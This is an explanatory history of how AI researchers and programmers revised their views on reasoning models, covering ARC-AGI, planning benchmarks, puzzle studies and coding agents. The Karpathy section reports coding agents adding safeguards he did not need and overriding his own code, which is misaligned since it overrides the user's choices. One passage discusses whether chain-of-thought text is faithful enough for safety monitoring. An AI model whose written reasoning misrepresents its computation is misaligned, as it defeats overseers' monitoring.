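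By 2025 Chollet was using the term "test-time adaptation" for methods that let a system change its own state to suit the problem in front of it. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a talk in which he said that AI research had turned to these methods in 2024. One method is to retrain the model briefly on the puzzle's examples, as Jack Cole's competition entry did. Another is to search for a program that fits them. A reasoning model uses a third method, writing a chain of thought. Its weights stay fixed, but everything it has written affects what it writes next. So o3 was still "frozen" in the sense that Chollet had complained about in June 2024, but it turned out that a frozen network could adapt a good deal by using its own earlier output.

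In mid-2024, Chollet's forecast put AGI ten years away, in about 2034. In August 2025, he put it five years away, in about 2030, so he had brought the date forward by around four years. His March 2026 forecast of the "early 2030s" was roughly the same.

These numbers are rough. He attached no probability to them, and if he was rounding to five or ten years, his forecast may have moved by two years or by six. The older figure also comes from his own later description of his earlier view. He gave no date in the June 2024 interview, so the new estimate is better documented than the size of the change.

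The revision fits what he had said beforehand. In June 2024 he told Patel that researchers had all the tools they needed for pattern recognition and almost none for deliberate reasoning. If he expected reasoning to take most of a decade and a working version appeared within months, it made sense to shorten his estimate considerably.

He still thought a good deal was missing, and in his 2025 talk he pointed to o3's very low scores on ARC-AGI-2. His company, Ndea, is trying to build a system that works more like a programmer. Neural networks would propose pieces of code from a growing library, a search procedure would assemble them into a program for each new problem, and the system would add whatever proved useful to the library. His shorter forecast doesn't mean he thinks larger LLMs will get to AGI by themselves, and he has a professional stake in the view that they won't.

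### Did scaling succeed or fail?

Chollet counts test-time adaptation as a departure from scaling because models that only grew larger made little progress on his benchmark. According to The Decoder, he pointed to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was far larger than earlier ones but did not write out a chain of thought before answering. It scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. By contrast, Cole's entry scored about 35% with brief retraining on each puzzle, although it had only 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading LLM. Neither comparison is even, because Cole had trained his model on millions of generated puzzles and OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the real ones, but a difference this large is hard to explain by size.

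In his o3 article, Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", which goes further than his evidence. In machine learning, "architecture" usually refers to the design of the network, and he had no information that OpenAI had changed it. He knew that the company had changed the training and let the model compute for longer. Computation also mattered to o3's result, and in the same article Chollet took the model's higher score with a larger compute budget as a sign that performance on novel tasks improves with more computation.

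Much of the disagreement is about what scaling means. Chollet was right that training the same kind of model on more text would not solve ARC-AGI, at least at the sizes anyone tried. Supporters of scaling were right if the term covers any effective way of putting more computation into LLMs, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The optimists Patel described in June 2024 used the term in this broader sense, and Chollet knew this because Patel had explained it to him twice in the interview.

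The same question arises about his doubt that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that he wasn't sure o3 still counted as an LLM, since it clearly did more than predict the next token. If o3 wasn't an LLM, Chollet's prediction was never tested. But a reasoning model is an LLM with further training, and most people in the field still called these systems LLMs.

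Chollet's use of the term "LLM" in June 2024 also counts against the excuse that o3 was not an LLM approach. He described Cole's method as one of the "LLM approaches", although it included test-time adaptation, and said that it added active inference to LLMs. He also said he would like to see "an LLM-type model" solve ARC at 80%. o3 writes out its reasoning, but that makes it no more different from an ordinary LLM than a model that retrains itself on every puzzle. By his usage at the time, o3 was an LLM approach and his prediction failed.

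Chollet had said in advance that models needed some way to adapt while answering, and the systems that made progress had one. He was wrong about how hard this would be to build and what form it would take. He had expected explicit program search guided by a neural network, but OpenAI got the result with an LLM writing ordinary language. Later systems moved somewhat towards his design. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 as a coding agent, it wrote programs and checked their predictions against the game, which addresses his objection that nobody can run a chain of thought. He had also told Patel that giving an LLM a tool for running code would be a legitimate way to solve ARC.

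### Replacing each benchmark

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, from 2019 until o3. Leading scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% a little over a year after its launch. In July 2026, four months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best OpenAI model scored 7.8% on it. The newsletter writer Alberto extrapolated from the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and predicted that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. Astra reached saturation in September with the harness that preserved its reasoning, but not with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

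Critics can reasonably ask whether any result would satisfy someone who brings out a new test whenever a model passes the old one. Chollet's changes of tone lend this criticism some support. In early December 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that ARC-AGI sought to measure "the essence of intelligence", and a month later he was stressing how basic it was. After o3, ARC Prize also began to require cost figures alongside scores. Cost does not appear in the 2019 formula, which counts how much experience a system needs, not how much computation it uses. The change had a practical reason, since a developer can now buy a higher score by letting a model run longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

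The dates mostly support Chollet against the idea that he replaces benchmarks to protect his old opinion. Work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun in 2022. In June 2024, before any reasoning model was public, he told Patel that ARC-AGI contained repetitive puzzles and that he planned to release a second version that year. He also said that a system that solved the benchmark without brute force would be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI. In the o3 article, he announced that a third version was under way and predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the second. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 3%. He also shortened his AGI forecast when a model passed the first test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was protecting his old opinion.

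A benchmark that models have passed can no longer distinguish between them, which is also a scientific reason to replace it. A pass can still leave questions open, and *PotARCin* (2026) returned to ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related tasks. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It describes its series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so the series has to keep changing for as long as there is a gap.

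Chollet has said the series would end when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In the o3 article he wrote that AGI will have arrived at that point. This is a more definite standard than many people offer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Nvidia's Jensen Huang nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave a definition or a threshold when they said, after Astra's release, that AGI had arrived. But Chollet's standard has no score attached, and it depends on how inventive the test designers are. They may fail to find such a task simply because they haven't looked in the right place, and a single odd task that they do find may matter very little.

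After Astra, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities. Most people cannot make original discoveries or redesign an AI system, so a benchmark of those abilities might no longer consist of tasks that are easy for people. If ARC Prize chose those abilities because it had run out of easy tasks that AI fails, that would be evidence of AGI by Chollet's standard. It has not given that reason, and housework in an unfamiliar home is still an obvious candidate for such a task if the test includes robots.

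### His statements around the time of Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored below 1%. Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra's improvement came within six months, so it counts as real progress by the standard he had set in advance, even at the lower score of 62.7%.

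Chollet gave his "early 2030s" estimate before the result, so it is unclear whether the result changed his forecast. ARC Prize's report on Astra thanks him for reviewing a draft, but its conclusions are the foundation's. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model it had ever tested. He made the comment for OpenAI's launch announcement, and Live Science quotes it in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Neither the report nor the article gives Chollet's forecast.

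In September 2026, Chollet returned to his 2021 prediction that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within ten to twenty years. He wrote that this was "looking obvious by the day", according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Elon Musk replied that the timeline was conservative. But Chollet's prediction is about how scientists will work and gives no date for AGI.

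In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet reprinted in October 2026. He gave two reasons: OpenAI had led the large laboratories to stop publishing their research, and the excitement over LLMs had drawn people and money away from other ideas. Six months later he praised an OpenAI model as a breakthrough, and within fourteen months he had halved his estimate of the time to AGI. Neither change contradicts the remark, since he could still believe that AGI would be closer if research had stayed open.

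## Do reasoning models reason, or only appear to?

Chollet took o3's score as a sign that the model could work out methods for unfamiliar problems. Other researchers wanted to know whether such scores came from reasoning. A model that solves a problem by reasoning should still succeed when someone renames the objects, and it should be able to reuse the rule it found. If it has only learned what solutions usually look like, it should do much worse on such tests. Kambhampati's group, a team at Apple and Mitchell's group all ran tests of this kind on reasoning models in 2024 and 2025.

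### Planning in plain and disguised words

In 2022 Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, a collection of planning tests, and has used it to test new models ever since. The group most often uses PlanBench's set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A correct plan has four steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on B. Mystery Blocksworld, which earlier LLMs had failed to solve, is the same puzzle with misleading names. "C is on A" becomes "C craves A", and the plan becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from B". The prompt states the conditions and effects of every action, so a solver can find the plan without knowing that the puzzle is about blocks.

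In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, within about a week of its release. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved without a worked example in the prompt. Fast Downward is a conventional planning program.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
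| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

The misleading names might have entered the training data by then, so the researchers also tried replacing them with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems, while earlier models had solved none. Recall of familiar plans can't easily explain that result. But o1-preview had solved nearly all the equivalent problems in plain words, so it still depended heavily on vocabulary.

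It also did badly on longer plans, solving only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. A cap on computation may explain part of this, because the amount of hidden reasoning seemed to level off on the harder problems.

The group then made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal that no plan could satisfy. o1-preview recognised 27 of them, which was progress, since earlier LLMs had almost never recognised an impossible problem. For 54 it wrote out a full plan, and for the other 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation. It also made a new kind of mistake, declaring 11.5% of the solvable problems in the random-string version impossible.

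Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on the plain version, and 100 problems cost about $42. Its speed and price are good reasons not to use it for these problems, but they have no bearing on whether it reasons.

### Newer models on planning problems

Most of these failures did not last. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help, and its scores varied so little between sets that it must have scored close to that on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, but it scored 100% on three of the four sets when it worked inside a system built around PDDL, a formal language for stating planning problems.

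Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks. Software checked every plan, and the models had no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, solved 245 problems. The best conventional planner, given half an hour per problem, solved 234.

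When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and the older GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero. So newer models still depend on familiar words, but the best one does so only slightly.

Gemini's chain of thought showed that it recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains despite the disguise. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. It might therefore have been drawing on solutions it had seen in training. If so, the disguise should have reduced its score much more in the four domains it never recognised. But by the published counts, it solved seven fewer problems with the disguise in each group of four domains.

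Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the question of whether LLMs can plan is being settled. The evidence supports them for problems like these, where the rules are complete and any valid plan is accepted. Gemini was still weak in some domains. For example, it solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while a standard planner solved 34. Conventional planners also use far less computation and remain better at finding the shortest plan. Because the test counted valid plans, it does not show whether newer models can recognise an impossible problem.

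### What Kambhampati conceded

In the o1 study, Kambhampati and his co-authors began using the term "large reasoning model". They wrote that earlier LLMs were roughly "approximate retrievers", while o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". They still claimed that ordinary LLMs cannot plan, but no longer applied that claim to every system built on an LLM.

Although a new label can be a way to avoid admitting an error, the distinction is mostly fair because Kambhampati's group had already made an exception for LLMs helped by outside checking software. The group describes training reasoning models as compiling the checker's signal into the model. But Kambhampati had recommended keeping the checker attached while the model worked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro now plans well without one.

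His group still recommends a checker. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), its fuller study of o1, describes reasoning models as much better at generating candidate plans but still fallible. A company that needs a guarantee would have to verify each plan with other software.

Kambhampati's main remaining objection is to how people interpret the chain of thought. In *Position* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues accept as "beyond dispute" that models perform better when they write intermediate text. But they deny that users can read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer, since training typically rewards only the answer. They also point out that R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek gave the version it released, R1, extra training to reduce this. A chain of thought may therefore resemble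 careful human working partly because the developer trained the model to write that way.

DeepSeek had also drawn attention to an "aha moment", when its model wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly understood something. A person says "aha" to express a change that has already happened in their mind. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, nothing comparable happens in the model, and the only difference at the next step is one more token in its input.

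This is a good reason not to treat "aha" as a report of insight, but it doesn't show that the text is useless to the model. Kambhampati's group suggests that the tokens may work like additions to the prompt that make a right answer more likely. Chollet, by contrast, thought that o3's chain of thought was a program written in ordinary language. Both ideas are compatible with high scores, so better results on planning tests can't show which is right.

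The disagreement matters in practice because some developers hope to detect dangerous behaviour by reading chains of thought. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kambhampati's group advised against relying on this in safety-critical work, because it saw only circumstantial evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation. The objection does not cover a coding agent's commands, which the group distinguished from the chain of thought because a command has a definite effect outside the model.

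### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became large enough. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, a checker-swapping game, and River Crossing. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, gave them up to 64,000 tokens, and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

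On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, even though they were well under their token limit. The Apple team suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers.

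In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of n disks, the solver first has to move the other n − 1 to the spare peg. After moving the largest disk, the solver has to move the n − 1 again to put them on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

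M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the method stays the same.

The next table shows what this means for a model that has to write out every move. It assumes ten tokens per move, a rough guess. The last column gives the chance of a perfect list if the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

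| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

On these assumptions, the answer for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, so even a perfect reasoner would fail. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus according to its human author, objects that the study mistook limits on output for limits on reasoning. That is right for the largest puzzles, but the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens.

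Occasional slips explain more of the collapse. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time, even though its reasoning didn't break down at any size. Slips would also explain why the models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm, which surprised the Apple team. A model that already knows the method but loses its place in a long list of moves gains little from being given the method. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand would probably make a mistake too, and a programmer would write a short program to do it.

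But a constant error rate does not fit all the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A system reliably following the algorithm should get about as far in both cases.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined two of the puzzles, suggests that the models may produce shorter chains of thought on hard problems because they somehow register that they cannot finish. The Apple team interpreted the same drop as a limit on how far extra computation can help. Token counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

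Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In each puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For puzzles with more than three pairs, the Apple team used a three-seat boat, which cannot get six or more pairs across. A model's failure to solve a puzzle with that many pairs is therefore no evidence about its reasoning. The *Comment* told researchers to check that a puzzle has a solution before testing models on it.

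The three-pair puzzle does have a solution, in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it too. In River Crossing it typically went wrong after about four moves, although it was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Neither output limits nor an accumulation of rare slips can explain an error so early. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of River Crossing in training because the web has fewer examples of it. This is the study's best evidence that the models were partly recalling solutions. It is not conclusive, because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple repeating method, while River Crossing requires a search with dead ends and so can be harder to solve even in fewer moves.

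Later models can produce much longer correct plans. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, models without tools wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps. These results show that the problem sizes at which the 2025 models collapsed were not a fixed limit for LLMs, though they don't repeat Apple's experiment because the problems were not Tower of Hanoi. Performance still falls as problems grow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems.

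### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles that are similar to those in ARC-AGI but simpler. Each puzzle tests one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

Two years later, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), with Mitchell as last author, tested three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked each model to complete the grid and state the rule behind it in words. They then judged whether the rule was the one the designers had intended, an unintended rule that also fitted the examples, or a wrong rule.

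One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received it as text, with a number standing for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary labels, so relabelling the colours could make the rule fail without changing the puzzle.

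The table gives the results with medium reasoning effort and access to the programming language Python. People saw only images.

| Solver | Right answers, text | Right answers, images | Right answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% (text) | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% (text) | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% (text) | 14.4% |
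| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% (images) | not comparable |

People score lower here than in the 2023 paper because the new study counted only first attempts. On text, o3 matched people's score, but accuracy overstated the models' ability. More than a quarter of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended. On images, accuracy understated the models' ability. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size from a picture.

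The true gap between people and o3 could be a good deal smaller than 20 points, because about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to o3's, though that is unlikely. People also worked from coloured pictures, and might use numerical shortcuts themselves if they had only a table of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but their point is that a high score on the text version does not by itself show humanlike abstraction.

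The researchers could check whether a model's stated rule described what it did by comparing the rule with the grid. The two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. Kambhampati's warning about chains of thought may not apply here, because the rule was part of the answer.

In a small follow-up in the same paper, the researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the ARC-AGI puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", without changing the underlying puzzles. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Unfamiliar symbols may simply be harder for a model to process, but the researchers think it had adapted too closely to the digits. As in Mystery Blocksworld, a change that shouldn't matter lowered the scores, but GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, whereas the LLMs of early 2024 had lost almost all of theirs when Kambhampati's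 group renamed the blocks.

### The 2026 follow-ups

In *PotARCin*, Mitchell, Beger and Yi went further by having models do five things besides solve each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle: write a program that applies the rule, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

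Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers calculated the equivalent figure from each model's actual pass rates, and every model exceeded it. They also checked whether variety mattered, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. One round of five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five rounds of a single test. So GPT-5.4 had some trouble carrying a rule from one use to another, but most of its failures came from ordinary inconsistency.

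No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of 50 newly made puzzles. This suggests that familiarity with the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which OpenAI and Anthropic have used in training, raised the earlier scores, although the new puzzles may also be harder. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and no outside group of people took the five tests, so it is unclear how far an ordinary person would outperform the models.

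For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including Beger and Yi, made 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It was good at finding the centre of something and bad at counting and comparing. The study tested only models with public weights, so the leading commercial systems might do much better.

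The same team examined the model's internal activity, which at any one point in processing a puzzle is a long list of numbers. They took one puzzle, a second that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and a third that required a different one. In the middle layers, the first puzzle's list was closer to the second's than to the third's 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%. Qwen3.5-27B had apparently formed some abstract representation of what each puzzle required, but Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the model uses it to produce its answers.

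Neither follow-up repeated the 2025 study's sorting of rules by hand or included GPT-6 Astra. Their results on other 2026 models still support the broader finding that a right answer doesn't prove the model has a rule it can apply consistently. The idea that the models only match surface patterns is less well supported, since Qwen3.5-27B groups puzzles by operation even when their appearance gives little help.

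### How their views changed

In early 2024, Kambhampati held that LLMs could neither produce nor check plans unaided. He now accepts that reasoning models plan far better and that intermediate text contributes to this. He still demands independent checks, and he rejects the idea that a chain of thought shows users how the model found its answer. In the terms used at the start of this history, he both revised a claim about what a kind of system can do and introduced a new definition. His papers on o1 and on intermediate tokens are about methods and reliability, not about when AGI will arrive.

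Mitchell had less to retract, because in 2023 she had treated it as an open question whether LLMs reason by abstraction. Her group has since partly answered it. Given ConceptARC puzzles as text, o3 solved them about as often as people did, and most of its right answers came with the intended rule. Yet in September 2026 she and her co-authors wrote that ARC-AGI-1 should not count as fully "solved", because models that produce the right grid often fail at other uses of the same rule. She had already distinguished abstraction from pattern matching in 2023, a year before o1, so she did not invent the distinction to avoid conceding what reasoning models had achieved, though a critic could still call the five new tests of rule use a new hurdle.

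## What did coding agents change in practitioners' views?

Many programmers judged reasoning models by using coding agents for their own work, rather than by controlled tests like those of Kambhampati's and Mitchell's groups. A good number of these programmers changed their minds between November 2025 and February 2026. The best-documented case is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he said that agents didn't work and that AGI was about a decade away. By February he had dropped the claim about agents, but he does not appear to have given a new date for AGI.

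### Karpathy before and after December 2025

Karpathy left OpenAI for the second time in 2024 and founded an education company, Eureka Labs, according to Fortune (2026). He was still running it in October 2025, when he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that people should compare an agent with an employee or an intern. He said agents could not do an intern's job because they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at operating a computer, and didn't remember what a user had told them. He thought these problems would take about ten years to solve, an intuition he drew from some 15 years of watching other people's predictions succeed or fail, not from a calculation.

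Karpathy's complaint about programming came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that he had just published, which covers every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine to synchronize the eight chips used for training, but the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard component used in most code on the internet. They also added safeguards he didn't need and called outdated functions. He concluded that agents were "not net useful" for this project and mostly used autocomplete, in which he starts a line and the model finishes it. He did find agents helpful for routine code. They also helped him rewrite one part in Rust, a language he knew less well, because he could test the new version against one he understood.

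Patel pointed out that this mattered for forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research. If agents are worst at code nobody has written before, they will be least useful in the labs that build new models. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". He had therefore linked when he expected AGI to the quality of coding agents before that quality changed.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the shares were reversed, according to his January post, which The Decoder describes in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. On 25 February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He credited the models, which he said had become better, more persistent and more coherent over long tasks. In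 March, while still independent of the large laboratories, he said in a podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*).

Karpathy's October and February statements only partly conflict. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed at the time that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like a hired worker. In February Karpathy was talking about coding agents, and a tool can finish programming jobs without being able to replace an employee. But his earlier "not net useful" remark was also about coding agents, and he reversed it.

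Karpathy even reversed his view of coding agents on the same program, nanochat. In October, he had found them more trouble than they were worth on this code. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes his post of 9 March, five months later, in which he reported leaving an agent to improve nanochat for about two days. It worked through some 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. The two jobs differ, though. Validation loss scores every change automatically, so an agent can keep the few that help and discard the rest. No automatic score shows whether 8,000 lines of code are well organised, which was closer to his complaint in October.

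At an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital on 20 April (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026), Karpathy called agents "kind of like these intern entities" (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). In October he had said that nobody would hire one as an intern. He still thought they needed supervision. While building an app for him, an agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although a customer may use one address to log in and another to pay. He was also baffled that a leading model could restructure 100,000 lines of code and still advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. He explained that models are best in subjects that their developers have a reason to care about and where answers can be checked automatically. He added that everything could ultimately be automated, but gave no date.

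Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he was to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two months earlier, according to Alberto, he had explained that he stayed outside the laboratories because employees face pressure over what they say, though he also thought that outsiders' judgement drifts because they can't see the newest work.

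In a post of October 2026, Karpathy estimated that about 20 million people use leading models professionally for programming and mathematics, and that about 5,000 people have access to more advanced systems inside the laboratories. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* notes that these numbers are deliberate approximations, not survey results. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that the more advanced systems can do in weeks what might have taken very experienced professionals years. He wrote that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift", while a few were watching "the curve going vertical". Karpathy probably belongs to the smaller group. He may know more than he did as an independent researcher, but outsiders can't check what he has seen, and he now works for a company that sells these models.

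A vertical curve is hard to reconcile with another nine years of waiting for AGI, but agents' weakness at writing original code was only one of his reasons for estimating a decade. He had also said that models lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn on the job, which a better coding agent does not necessarily have. By his own reasoning, he should have shortened his estimate, though nobody can say by how much. He gave the ten-year estimate in October 2025 and may no longer hold it.

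### What software engineers reported

Several well-known programmers described a similar change that winter. They are software engineers, not machine learning researchers, so their experience is good evidence about programming but weak evidence about AGI.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the website-building toolkit Ruby on Rails and co-owns the software company 37signals, said in the summer of 2025 that he disliked having AI complete his code while he typed. Heinemeier Hansson (2026) wrote in *Promoting AI agents* on 7 January that agents could now make production-grade contributions to real programs. He had used them to fix small bugs, finish substantial features and draft larger ones, and he reviewed the results. Some people claimed that agents wrote 90% of their code, but he said he was nowhere near that unless he lowered his standards.

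Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, changed his advice more sharply. In July 2025 he told programmers to avoid agents and to move code by hand between their editor and a chatbot to stay in control. In January 2026, in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, he wrote that for most projects, writing the code yourself no longer made sense, except for fun.

In *November Inflection*, the software design author Martin Fowler (2026) dates the change to November 2025 and points to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness. He relies mostly on other people's accounts, including one by the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. Fowler also mentions that people who had been too busy to try the new models finally had time over the Christmas holidays. Part of the apparent jump in December may therefore reflect more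 people paying attention.

The engineers disagreed about what had improved. Karpathy credited the models, while Heinemeier Hansson thought the tools mattered more, because agents could now run tests, search documentation and use web services. If he is right, the improvement in the winter of 2025 is weaker evidence of progress in the models themselves, although a model still has to be good enough to use the tools.

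A gradual improvement can also feel sudden to the person using it. Suppose a change takes an hour to write by hand, and it takes 20 minutes to instruct an agent and review its work. If the result is no good, the programmer throws it away and still spends the hour. When the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is

20 + 60 × (1 − p)

| Agent's success rate | Average time with the agent | Compared with an hour by hand |
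|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68 minutes | 8 minutes lost |
| 33% | 60 minutes | no difference |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes saved |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 28 minutes saved |
| 95% | 23 minutes | 37 minutes saved |

An agent that improves from 20% to 50% goes from wasting its user's time to saving it. The figures are invented, but they show how a programmer could honestly call agents useless in October and indispensable in January without any leap in the underlying models. Willison, whom Fowler quotes, similarly describes models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". The calculation leaves out bugs that the review misses, which may take up far more than 20 minutes later. Karpathy warned in January that the remaining errors were subtle and conceptual, like those of a hasty junior developer.

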